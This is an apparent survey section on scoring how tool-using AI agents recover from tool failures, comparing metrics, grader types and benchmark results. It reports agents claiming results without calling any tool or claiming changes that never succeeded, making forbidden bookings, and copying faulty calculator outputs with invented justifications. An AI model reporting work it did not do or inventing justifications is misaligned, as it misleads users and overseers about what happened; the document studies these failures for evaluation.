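Waiting matters because many clients may retry at once. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between model providers, describes 100 simultaneous requests reaching a backup provider whose limit may be as low as 15 a minute. If every rejected client waits exactly two seconds, they all retry together and exhaust the limit again, producing thousands of requests a minute. Longer waits with random variation, known as jitter, ended the cycle. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, specifies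 that clients should back off with jitter when the server gives no wait time.

Deployed systems often don't wait before retrying, even when the server specifies how long to wait. Chen and colleagues attached a ten-second Retry-After header to 503 and 429 responses from websites they controlled. None of the search services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI waited ten seconds and then retried. OpenAI's retried the 503 too early and didn't retry the 429, Anthropic's retried neither, and xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests. The software that fetches pages may make these decisions before any error reaches the model, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models themselves would wait. Waiting would not always have helped, because a temporary fault at a website can in effect be permanent for the agent. In tests lasting up to about 11 hours, Anthropic's service kept a record of failed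 pages and did not fetch them again after Chen and colleagues had fixed them.

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest test of whether an agent waits when it should. Its 33 tasks run on a simulated clock, on which a download might take eight seconds. The server logs each request and a program checks the log, so an agent can't pass by claiming to have waited. One failure label, "BACKOFF_VIOLATION", marks a retry sent before the Retry-After period has ended.

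On a task that tests patience with rate limits, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.00. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to aggressive retries by more capable models. The 0.80 is odd because the paper describes three runs per task, which would allow only scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The result is a good reason to repeat the test on current models, but a single task with older models doesn't establish a trend.

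A benchmark needs more than a clock to penalise an agent for waiting too long. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of running an online business, limits each working day to 600 simulated minutes. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes and opening a store takes 60. The agent can use a wait tool to skip to the next morning, but it loses the rest of the day.

An evaluator could combine these ideas for the Lisbon search as follows:

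```
on each search call:
    clock = clock + 2 seconds
    if this is the first search:
        reopens = clock + 30 seconds
        return 429, "retry after 30 seconds"
    if clock < reopens:
        early_retries = early_retries + 1
        return 429 with the remaining wait
    return the flight list

on wait(n):
    clock = clock + n seconds
```

An agent that calls wait(30) gets the flights on its second search. One that keeps retrying without a pause gets them on its sixteenth, after 14 early retries. Both can then make the right booking, and an end-state check would rate them equally, so the scorer has to count early retries separately. An agent that waits an hour would also pass, unless the task includes a deadline, such as a fare that expires after ten minutes.

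## How is the outcome after a failure scored?

Most recovery scores are based on how many tasks an agent completes without injected faults and how many it completes with them. Evaluators combine these counts in different ways, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Five scores for two models

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on the same 100 tasks, once without a fault (the clean run) and once with a fault prepared (the fault run). Model A completes 90 tasks in its clean runs and 72 in its fault runs. Model B completes 50 and 45, respectively.

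| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success under fault | completed fault runs / all fault runs | 72% | 45% | A |
| Absolute drop | completion rate − success under fault | 18 points | 5 points | B |
| Retained share | success under fault / completion rate | 80% | 90% | B |
| Success under fault, given clean success | tasks completed in both runs / tasks completed clean | 70/90 = 78% | 36/50 = 72% | A |
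| Recovery rate | accepted responses / exposed runs | 63/90 = 70% | 24/60 = 40% | A |

Success under fault matters most to someone choosing an agent to book flights, because a customer benefits only from completed bookings. Model A scores much higher on that measure. The drop and the retained share measure how much of its usual performance a model loses, and both favour B because it completes fewer tasks even without faults. A model that completes 5% of tasks can't drop by more than 5 points, and one that completes nothing has a perfect drop of zero. The retained share removes that limit by dividing by the fault-free completion rate, but it can still favour a weak model, whose few clean successes are probably on short, easy tasks where a fault does less damage.

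Rabanser and colleagues use the retained share, capped at 1:

R_fault = min(success under fault / completion rate, 1)

The cap keeps the score between 0 and 1 but biases it slightly downward. If a fault has no real effect, chance will push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, and the cap removes only the upward errors. A larger problem is that the formula includes runs in which no fault fired. If a fault reaches only half the runs, an agent that fails every affected run still retains about half its completion rate. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults with a fixed probability of 0.2 and find that most models score close to the maximum, which may be partly because some runs had no fault.

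The fourth score in the table needs paired runs. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, a benchmark of faults in business workflows, define it as

CRSR = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is 1 if the clean run in pair i succeeded, and Fᵢ is 1 if the fault run did. The abbreviation stands for conditional recovery success rate. It leaves out tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway. In their main experiment, agents completed 83.54% of 2,880 clean runs and 39.03% of the matching fault runs, and the CRSR was 46.72%. On one workflow, no clean run succeeded in 240 attempts, so the score there is zero divided by zero and has no value.

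In that experiment the CRSR equals the retained share, because no agent succeeded under a fault after failing the matching clean run. Otherwise the retained share is higher. Model B completed nine tasks under the fault that it had failed in its clean run, which raises its retained share to 90% but leaves its CRSR at 72%. An evaluator can't calculate the CRSR from the two success rates alone. With the same rates, Model B's CRSR could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on which tasks it completed.

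Conditioning on a single clean success can make a harmless fault look harmful, because agents vary from run to run. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task and the fault has no effect, the CRSR will be about 50%. An evaluator can detect this by running each task clean a second time and calculating the same score for the two clean runs.

The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent encountered the fault. In the example, A encountered it in 90 runs and B in only 60, perhaps because B often went wrong before calling the broken tool. Of B's 45 successes under fault, 21 came from runs in which it never encountered the fault, leaving 24 recoveries in 60 runs, or 40%. Recovery here requires completing the task, so that 40% still reflects B's general weakness as well as its handling of the fault.

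Evaluators still have to choose a scoring rule when they use more elaborate statistics. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to fit a model with one parameter for the severity of errors and another for recovery. The scoring rule determined both parameters, regardless of the data.

### ToolMaze's recovery rate and recovery cost

Zhu and colleagues separate the response to the fault from the rest of the task. Their Perturbation Recovery Rate is

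PRR = exposed runs with a valid recovery / exposed runs

An agent makes a valid recovery if it retries after a transient fault, switches to another approach, or stops when the task has become impossible. If the Lisbon flight search returns a 503 and the agent retries it successfully but then books the wrong flight, the run counts as both a recovery and a failed task.

Their second metric, Recovery Cost, measures wasted tool calls. For one exposed run it is

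cost = 1 − (c* / max(c, c*)) × s

where c is the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and s is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that needed 4 calls and used 8 has a cost of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. One that used exactly 4 has a cost of 0. A failed run always costs 1, however few calls it used.

A cost of 1 doesn't always mean an outright failure to recover, although Zhu and colleagues describe it that way. The formula also gives a cost of 1 to the agent that recovered from the 503 and then booked the wrong flight.

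The average has a more serious flaw. Zhu and colleagues divide the total cost of the exposed runs by the number of all runs, so every unexposed run counts as zero, the same as a perfect recovery. If five of ten runs are exposed, and three of those fail at a cost of 1 each and two succeed at a cost of 0.5 each, the total cost is 4. That averages 0.4 over all ten runs but 0.8 over the five that met the fault. ToolMaze limits the problem by attaching its faults to whichever equivalent tool the agent picks, but an agent that breaks down before reaching the faulty step still lowers its average cost. The error carries into the benchmark's overall ranking, which averages success, PRR and one minus this cost. Dividing by the number of exposed runs would fix the error.

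### Credit for a correct stop

A scorer that accepts only completed tasks penalizes an agent that rightly stops when a fault is permanent. Sah and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks can fail an agent for halting safely.

ToolMaze, by contrast, counts a correct stop on a single-route task as both a recovery and a task success. Single-route tasks make up 100 of its 400 tasks, so an agent that quit at every permanent error would score 25% without completing any. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 27% success rate with explicit permanent faults is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its successes were stops.

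The prompt also affects how fair this credit is. ToolMaze's failure-aware prompt tells agents that if no tool can complete a step, they should stop and say which step failed. The standard prompt tells them to complete every sub-task and doesn't mention stopping, so an agent has to guess that the scorer will accept a stop.

If a score counts stops and completed tasks together, very different agents can look the same. Suppose a fault occurs in 100 runs, and the agent could get past it in 60.

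| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 60 possible | 50 | 20 |
| Correct stops, of 40 impossible | 10 | 40 |
| Merged score | 60% | 60% |

Agent X carries on in 30 runs where it should have stopped, and may be inventing results. Agent Y always stops when it should, but it leaves 40 tasks unfinished that could still have been completed. An operator would want to give X better checks and Y more persistence. The merged score of 60% shows neither problem, so evaluators should report the two rates separately.

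To do this, the evaluator has to decide before the run whether each combination of task and fault is solvable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses a similar scheme for customer-service agents, based on whether a task calls for a database change and whether the agent made one. The four possible outcomes are a correct action, a correct refusal, a missed action and a premature commitment, which is a change the agent should not have made. If the Lisbon search is permanently down, for instance, the agent should not change the database, so any booking is a premature commitment.

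An agent that made no booking may still have handled the failure badly, by looping until the harness cut it off or by telling Ana Reis that she had a seat. Mazumder and Lia exclude such cases from their "safe_abort" label, which applies only if the agent stopped and explained why. Their other labels are "recovered", "propagated" for an agent that treated faulty data as correct, and "crashed". A safe abort can still be premature, so full credit for a stop should require that the task was impossible, that the agent left no unwanted changes behind, and that it correctly stated in its final message what failed.

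### Scoring each stage

An agent can fail a task because it didn't notice the fault, or because it noticed but couldn't work around it. Automatic checks on tool results might fix the first problem, while the second may require another tool. A single outcome score doesn't distinguish between the two, so some evaluators also score whether the agent noticed the fault and whether it found a workaround.

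| Stage | Measure | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent treats the faulty result as a problem | It may notice and write nothing, or report problems that don't exist |
| Changing plan | The next call differs from the failed one | After a transient fault, an identical retry is right |
| Recovering | The final state matches a reference | Clean runs can also end in different states |
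| Repeating calls | Three or more calls in a row go to the same tool | Some tasks need several such calls |
| Extra steps | Steps used, minus the average in clean runs | A step limit cuts long runs short |
| Honest final report | The final message matches the log | The scorer needs a reliable log |

Kraishan measures every stage in the table except the final report. To score noticing, a model judge reads one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. The judge isn't told whether the evaluator injected a fault. It also reads a step from the middle of each clean run to provide a baseline for false alarms. Without that baseline, an agent that complained about every result would score highly on noticing.

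A change of plan is harder to interpret. Kraishan counts one whenever the next call uses a different tool or different arguments, so an agent that sensibly repeats the same call after a timeout that clears immediately scores zero on this measure. The measure describes behaviour and shouldn't be added to a total score as if higher were always better.

For recovery, Kraishan compares the final state of the environment with the state the same model reached in a clean run of the same task:

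agreement = matching fields / fields in the clean run's final state

A run counts as recovered only if its agreement with the clean run is 1. This keeps a model's general weakness out of the score, but a model that books the wrong flight in both runs also counts as recovered. The reference also varies from run to run, since two clean runs of the same model and task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. That rate ranged from 84.4% for the non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7% for three other models. A recovery rate of 60% may therefore mean that the fault did almost no harm, and comparing it with 100% would attribute ordinary variation to the fault.

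The measure of extra steps also depends on the baseline. Kraishan subtracts the model's average number of steps in runs without injected failures, while ToolMaze compares the agent with the shortest possible recovery. An agent that always makes twice as many calls as it needs would score zero on Kraishan's measure of extra steps and about 0.5 on ToolMaze's. Kraishan also stopped every run after 15 tool calls, and 27% of runs reached that limit, so the measured number of extra steps is probably too low.

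The agent's final report needs its own score because the database can end up the same whether the report is honest or false. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) checks these reports with fixed rules. Every value in the answer, such as a temperature, price or date, must come from the correct tool result or the user's request, or follow from the results by a simple calculation. Any change the agent claims to have made must appear in the log. A run counts as fabricated if the agent reports results without having run any tool, or claims a change that never succeeded. Agents reported results without running a tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, even though many of these runs had no injected fault. A large part of the cause was that the harness accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and then never ran the tool.

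### End-state checks, rules and model judges

An evaluator can grade a run by checking the end state, applying fixed rules to the log, or having a language model judge the transcript. Model judges are popular because they need no reference answer, but their verdicts can differ greatly from those of the other two methods.

Im compared all three on 2,160 runs of airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The runs had no injected tool failures, but many of the tasks required the agent to refuse a request, which is close to a correct stop. A gpt-4.1-mini judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the end-state check. Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand for whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The end-state check agreed with these labels in an estimated 82% of runs and the judge in 58%. A simple rule that checked only whether a change was expected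 and whether one occurred agreed with them in 77%.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a run twice, so repeating the judgement would not have exposed its errors. It also passed all 11 runs in which the human raters confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the airline's policy protected. The end-state check and the simple rule both caught all 11.

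A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped only partly, passing 6 of the 11. When Im added the policy document to its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the human raters considered fully correct. A recovery benchmark graded this way would reject most good recoveries. Newer judges may do better, but the result shows that an evaluator has to test the judge and its prompt together.

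Rules and end-state checks also miss some errors. Im's rule missed 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. An end-state check can catch wrong content, but Kraishan notes that a corrupted value may leave the final state unchanged if the agent only reads it and passes it on. For example, the agent might give a customer a false fare in a message.

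The choice of grader can also hide the effect of a fault. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, and compared each run with a clean run of the same task. Across the same 1,085 pairs, wrong answers rose by 22.0 percentage points when graded by a rule-based validator, but by only 2.5 points when graded by a panel of three model judges. Much of this gap arises because the judges had only a description of the task to compare the answer with, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't check whether a temperature was right.

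### How well do judges agree with people?

Researchers usually test a judge against human raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when most runs have the same label. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, one judge checked whether the simulated user had behaved properly. The judge agreed with a human rater on 77% of 100 runs. But the rater had passed 90 of them, so chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement, and kappa was only 0.14.

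| Source | What the judge decided | Kappa against human raters |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillForgeBench* (2026) | Whether a run met each item on a checklist | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Mazumder and Lia | Recovered, safe abort, propagated or crashed | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| Mazumder and Lia | Whether the agent noticed the fault | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Mazumder and Lia | Whether the agent told the user it was unsure | 0.69 to 0.73 |
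| Kraishan | Whether the agent treated the result as a problem | 0.69 |
| Kraishan | No reaction, acknowledged, or explained away | 0.47 |
| Gurram | Whether the answer was correct, given a task description | 0.21 to 0.72 |

These figures come from different tasks and judges, so small differences mean little. The clearest comparison is in Kraishan's study, where replacing three labels with a yes-or-no question raised kappa from 0.47 to 0.69. *SkillForgeBench*, which grades agents against written instructions, also uses narrow questions and has the highest agreement. Mazumder and Lia's two human raters agreed with each other at 0.66 to 0.85, about as well as the judge agreed with them. Mazumder and Lia still use fixed rules to decide whether a run passes, and use the judge only for diagnosis.

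Two judges with similar kappas can still give different scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* compared four judge models with the majority verdict of three people on 100 runs. All four showed substantial agreement with the human verdict, but one passed too many runs, while Claude Sonnet erred towards failing them. If the judge changes between two evaluations, the difference in scores could therefore be mistaken for a change in the agents' performance.

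Human annotators can also agree with each other and be wrong. Gurram's three annotators agreed closely, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.88, but disagreed with the validator on 18 runs. When Gurram checked these runs against the actual tool results, the evidence supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the runs, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool. In four, the agent had correctly refused a request, such as booking an occupied time slot, and the annotators had marked it wrong because their reference assumed that the request had succeeded.

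Fixed rules need checking as well. In the same benchmark, the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so Gurram rebuilt the correct calls from the requests. Using the stored lists would have cut the measured accuracy on clean runs from 46.8% to 27.5%.

For the Lisbon task, an evaluator could check the booking database for the right booking and count early retries in the call log. A judge would then only have to decide whether the final message is true, using the log. Before trusting that judge, the evaluator should hand-label a sample of runs that includes plenty of correct stops and false claims. If nearly every run in the sample is a plain success, a judge that passes everything will look accurate.

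## What does a recovery score show that a completion rate hides?

A separate recovery score is useful only if it adds information that the completion rate lacks. Published results suggest that it does, because models can differ in how they react by default to an error they could all handle, and in what they do when no retry will help. When a retry is enough and the agent makes one, the recovery score mostly repeats the completion rate.

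### A change of rank in ToolMaze

The most detailed comparison is the ToolMaze experiment. Zhu and colleagues wrote 270 simulated tools by hand, for areas such as travel, finance and shopping, and had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combine them into 400 tasks. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of the four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 instances. An agent gets at most 25 steps per run.

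The tasks come in four structures, with 100 tasks each. A linear task is one chain of about five calls in which no tool has a substitute. In the second structure, the agent can substitute for a single tool, and in the third, it can swap one multi-tool route for another. The fourth combines both patterns and has the longest tasks, which need 11 calls on average.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, all at least a generation old by December 2026. They ran the fault conditions with a standard prompt and again with a prompt that warns of tool failures. The table gives percentage success rates for seven of the models under explicit faults only.

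| Model | Clean | Transient | Transient, warned | Permanent | Permanent, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 75.5 | 27.0 | 39.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.0 | 66.25 | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 65.25 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68.0 | 71.25 | 34.75 | 46.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 44.25 | 22.75 | 25.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.25 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 15.5 | 27.75 |
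| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.25 | 48.75 | 18.75 | 24.0 |

Of nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on clean tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came fifth. When a tool returned an error that a single retry would clear, they swapped places. DeepSeek's score fell by less than 2 points and Claude's by 28, which put DeepSeek 19 points ahead. Over 400 tasks, that gap is far too large to be chance. Claude's 7-point lead on clean tasks is less certain, but a lead that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Someone choosing between the two by completion rate would have picked the agent that did much worse when a tool briefly failed.

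### What did the warning change?

With the warning, Claude's success under transient faults rose to 75.5%, almost its clean score. Claude moved back ahead of DeepSeek, though the margin could be due to chance.

The short warning begins "Tools may occasionally fail or return unexpected data". It includes a request to check that results make sense, a note that other combinations of tools may work, and an instruction to stop when no tool works. It has no instruction to retry, and the word "retry" appears only in a sample final message about a task aborted "after retry".

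A model that needs only a warning to recover almost certainly had the ability already. This is clearest on the linear tasks, because repeating the call is the only way to get past a transient fault there. Claude completed 87% of these tasks in clean runs. Without the warning, it completed 36% when the fault was injected and recovered in 44% of the runs that exposed it to the fault. With the warning, it completed 80% and recovered in 93% of exposed runs. Without the warning, the fault also reduced completion from 87% to 47% for GLM-5.1 and from 68% to 37% for MiniMax M2.7.

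The first gap between Claude and DeepSeek therefore mostly measured default behaviour, meaning what a model does after an error when its instructions don't mention errors. This is useful to anyone who deploys a model with a bare prompt. In a live chat, reporting a 503 and leaving the next step to the user may do little harm, but ToolMaze counts the run as a failure. A paragraph of instructions removed nearly all of the gap, so the gap is a poor measure of what Claude can do.

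Across the seven models in the table, the correlation between clean scores and transient-fault scores is 0.69 without the warning and 0.87 with it, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but much of the information the transient-fault score added to the completion rate disappeared once every model had the same warning.

The paper says only the fault runs received the warning, but its results list a second set of clean scores under the warned prompt. The nine clean scores changed by between −3.5 and +2.5 points from the first set to the second. If the second set did include the warning, it made little difference when nothing failed. If the second set was a plain rerun, the changes show how much a score can vary by chance. Either way, they are too small to explain Claude's gain of 26.5 points.

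Other experiments also suggest that agents often fail because they haven't worked out what is wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of unreliable tool environments, gave models that had failed a task a brief explanation of the problem with the tools. This turned most failures into successes, for models ranging from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.4 Mini. Woo and colleagues cite a later use of ToolMaze in which notes attached to the tool results raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Both kinds of help identified the actual fault, which a general warning does not do.

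A warning can also make results worse. On tasks with alternative multi-tool routes, when the prompt included the warning, GPT-5.5's success with transient faults fell from 74% to 64%, and its recovery rate with permanent faults fell from 11% to 5%. On linear tasks, where stopping is the right response to a permanent fault, GPT-5.5 with the warning responded correctly in 86% of exposed runs. The instruction about stopping probably made the model stop too readily.

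### Stopping and finding another route

Even with the warning, models' success rates differ when a fault is permanent. GLM-5.1 completed 6 percentage points more of the clean tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a borderline difference, but its success rate was 10 points lower with a permanent fault and the warning. Separating the linear tasks from the rest shows where the 10-point gap comes from.

| Model, with the warning | Linear tasks: stopped correctly | Other tasks: completed by another route |
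|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 46% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16% | 44% |

More than half of DeepSeek's overall lead over GLM-5.1 comes from the linear tasks. Gemini stopped correctly far more often than the other three but found another route least often. Its overall score with permanent faults is higher than Claude's (42.5% versus 39.5%), but the two agents have nearly opposite weaknesses.

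A completion rate on clean runs can't show whether an agent stops when it should, because a solvable task with no injected failures never gives it a good reason to stop. An agent that always keeps going scores no worse for it. Clean runs don't test rerouting much either, because the first route works.

### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues argue further that recovery is a distinct capability, which models don't acquire just by getting bigger. Their main evidence is a pair of straight-line fits for the six open-weight models, of the form

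score = a + b × log₁₀(total parameters)

With each tenfold increase in size, clean success rises by 17.85 percentage points and the average recovery rate by 4.88, so clean success rises 3.66 times as fast. Iannillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the title of their MCP study, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

The six models come from only four developers, and the fitted line is wrong within the one family that allows a direct check. Qwen3.5-397B is about eleven times the size of Qwen3.5-35B, so the line predicts a gain of about 19 points in clean success. The actual gain was half a point, from 41.5% to 42.0%. The steep slope comes mainly from the gap between the Qwen models, all near 42%, and the much stronger GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which differ from them in training as well as size.

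Size does help the Qwen models on other tasks. In AgentCE-Bench, a set of planning puzzles from Yang and colleagues, the same two models scored 69.1% and 84.9% without injected faults. Across developers, though, size predicted scores poorly. Qwen3.5-27B scored 74.7%, while GLM-4.7, with 358 billion parameters, scored 46.9%.

Total parameters are also a questionable measure. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion and Qwen3.5-35B uses 3 billion. Qwen3.6-27B has the fewest total parameters of the six models, but it uses all 27 billion, more than either of the other two Qwens.

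Silent faults make up half the weight of the recovery average. With the standard prompt, all six open-weight models recovered from these faults in fewer than 13% of exposed runs. Scores so close to zero have little room to vary with model size, so the average varies less too. If the silent-fault scores don't change with size at all, the slope for explicit faults alone would be about 9.8 points per tenfold increase in size, and the ratio would fall from 3.66 to about 1.8.

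The two Qwen3.5 models show the opposite pattern for explicit permanent faults. Their clean success was nearly equal, but the larger model recovered from these faults in 28.4% of exposed runs, against 22.9% for the smaller. The larger model did slightly worse with silent faults, so both had an average recovery rate of about 29.5%. The 5.5-point difference could be chance, so it doesn't prove that recovery grows faster than completion. These results do show that the 3.66 figure depends heavily on which models and faults are included.

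### Princeton's near-perfect scores

The Princeton study seems to contradict ToolMaze. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's 165 questions, which call for web searches, files and code, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, chosen because earlier researchers had checked them for errors. Overall reliability, which includes consistency and calibrated confidence, improved much more slowly than accuracy. Fault robustness was an exception, with most models already near the maximum.

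Fault scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's public results site are high. In its *Robustness on GAIA*, seven of the nine agents with the best overall robustness have a fault score between 0.93 and 1.00, meaning they kept at least 93% of their normal accuracy. The other two scored 0.81 and 0.87 and were the least accurate of the nine, at 22% and 20%. The agent at 0.81 lost about four percentage points, or seven questions in a single pass through GAIA. In the leaderboard's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*, the leading agents all scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

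This metric barely separates models. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same ratio to reworded instructions, and there the same GAIA agents range from 0.70 to 0.94, so the formula itself isn't the cause.

The injector may explain most of the ceiling. It selects each call for a fault with probability 0.2, then makes up to three attempts to recover, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The paper describes these attempts as the agent's own retries. In its pseudocode, however, the loop runs inside the wrapper around the tool, before the model has received anything. The model sees a fault only if all three attempts fail:

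0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

On that reading, about 2% of calls return an error to the model, instead of 20%. A run of ten calls would have a 19% chance of at least one visible error, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached the model. Even an agent that failed every time it saw an error would keep about 81% of its completion rate on ten-call tasks. Scores near 1 would then be almost guaranteed and would partly measure the wrapper's retries. This holds only if the experiments followed the pseudocode, which the released code could confirm.

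The choice of faults matters too. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of the mix, so nearly all the faults are explicit. The injector also decides at random on each call whether to inject a fault, so a model that sees an error can almost always get past it by calling the tool again. ToolMaze calls faults like these explicit transient faults.

The two studies largely agree on faults of this kind. GPT-5.5, which appears in both, has a fault score of 1.000 in Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Applying Princeton's ratio to its ToolMaze results for explicit transient faults gives 67.25 / 70.0 = 0.96, even without the warning. With the warning, the ratio is 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and both Qwen models in the table, and only 0.78 for MiniMax M2.7. The seven models score between 0.45 and 0.67 on explicit permanent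 faults with the warning, but Princeton's test contains almost no faults like those.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept this only for a model with perfect accuracy, and argue that below that point, equally accurate models can still differ in reliability. Their results support this argument for consistency, where they show large differences, but not for recovery, where almost all fault scores are at the ceiling and the two clear exceptions on GAIA belong to very weak agents. They acknowledge that the faults they inject cover a limited range of those agents meet in use, and leave out changed data structures and new versions of a service.

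### AgentNoiseBench and newer tests

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models using much harsher disturbances. They had a language model write damaged tool results and confusing user messages, and tuned its instructions to disrupt a reference agent, such as o3, as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. They then used the same instructions to test every model. The damaged tool results included failed calls, missing data, false or misleading content, and irrelevant text.

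Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% across all disturbances, and failed calls lowered it more than any other tool-side disturbance. Most models also did worse when a disturbance came in the middle of a run than when it came near the start or end.

The order of the best models also changed. On τ²-bench, Qwen3-Max with reasoning switched on led the clean runs with 0.87, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.81, but with tool noise GPT-5.2 led by 0.61 to 0.56. This reversal is an exception. Across the 25 model settings in the τ²-bench results, which count reasoning modes separately, clean and noisy scores have a correlation of 0.92, so the clean score predicts the noisy one fairly well.

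The models varied more in the share of clean performance they kept, from 0.53 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.81 for o3. o3's top score is reassuring, because tuning the adversary against o3 might have biased the results against it.

In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models tend to be less robust in most scenarios. Their τ²-bench results for tool noise don't fit this well, because six of the eight models they tested both with and without reasoning kept a larger share of their noise-free score when reasoning was on. The benchmark's scores also combine recovery with the ability to ignore irrelevant text, so they can't isolate how an agent responds to a failed call.

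Newer models seem to have reached the ceiling on at least some explicit faults. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026, not the author of ReliabilityBench) injected tool errors while agents carried out set tasks in GitLab, a code management platform. GPT-4o mini improved when the prompt included revised recovery advice, while Sol and Claude models already completed the recoverable cases without it. The tasks were fairly easy, because the prompt supplied the exact text the agent had to enter.

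Advice didn't reliably help in that benchmark. The main experiment, with 1,944 planned runs, compared advice with a neutral reminder in three settings. With advice, success was 8.33 points lower in one setting, unchanged in another and 1.06 points higher in the third, but missing results left the last two comparisons inconclusive. ToolMaze's warning may therefore not transfer to other tasks and agents. On six related tasks, the revised advice led to 161 correct final states in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback.

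Another study, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), suggests that the problem is not solved in general. It reports that having agents reflect on their errors did not make recovery reliable in tests with real file permissions and databases.

### When is a separate score worth reporting?

UndoBench provides the clearest example of completion rates hiding differences in recovery. Sah and colleagues compared three ways of handling failures, and each completed 802 of 960 clean runs. Among those 802 tasks, plain retries succeeded under a fault in 42.8%, an automated undo method in 43.9%, and a method that makes repeated calls harmless in 53.5%. The clean runs could not distinguish the methods because they only matter once something fails. However, the 10.7-point spread comes from the software around the model, so it isn't evidence about whether recovery is a separate capability of models.

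A small model can also recover better without further training. *Bench2Robust* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent a list of alternative tools and a record of which recoveries have worked. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate by 16.8 percentage points on tasks without alternatives and by 11.7 points on tasks with them. A recovery score therefore depends at least partly on the information the agent has.

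The evidence doesn't show that recovery is a single capability distinct from general competence. Retrying, rerouting and stopping vary separately between models, and prompts affect each of them. A single recovery score averages these behaviours, and how it relates to the completion rate depends on which behaviours the faults require.

For explicit transient faults, an evaluator can check with little effort whether the recovery score is informative by running each model with and without a short warning. If the warning raises a low score to the clean level, the model needs a better prompt, and the recovery ranking adds little else. If all the models already score near their clean level without the warning, the evaluator can drop these faults or use them only as a regression test.

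Permanent faults should have their own score, split into correct stops and completed reroutes. Kraishan's finding that only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery supports this. In the Lisbon booking, if the flight search returns a single 503 error, the scores will mostly reflect how well agents book flights. If the search fails permanently, the test shows which agents try a second search tool and which can tell Ana Reis that they have no flight for her.

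## What happens when a tool returns a wrong answer without an error?

Agents usually notice a tool failure when the tool returns an error. When a result looks normal but is wrong, they often use it, and the mistake can reach the user even in a run scored as a success.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator result. To simulate a broken calculator, they changed one digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so that (2 + 3) × 5 might come out as 21, 205 or −25. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than with no calculator.

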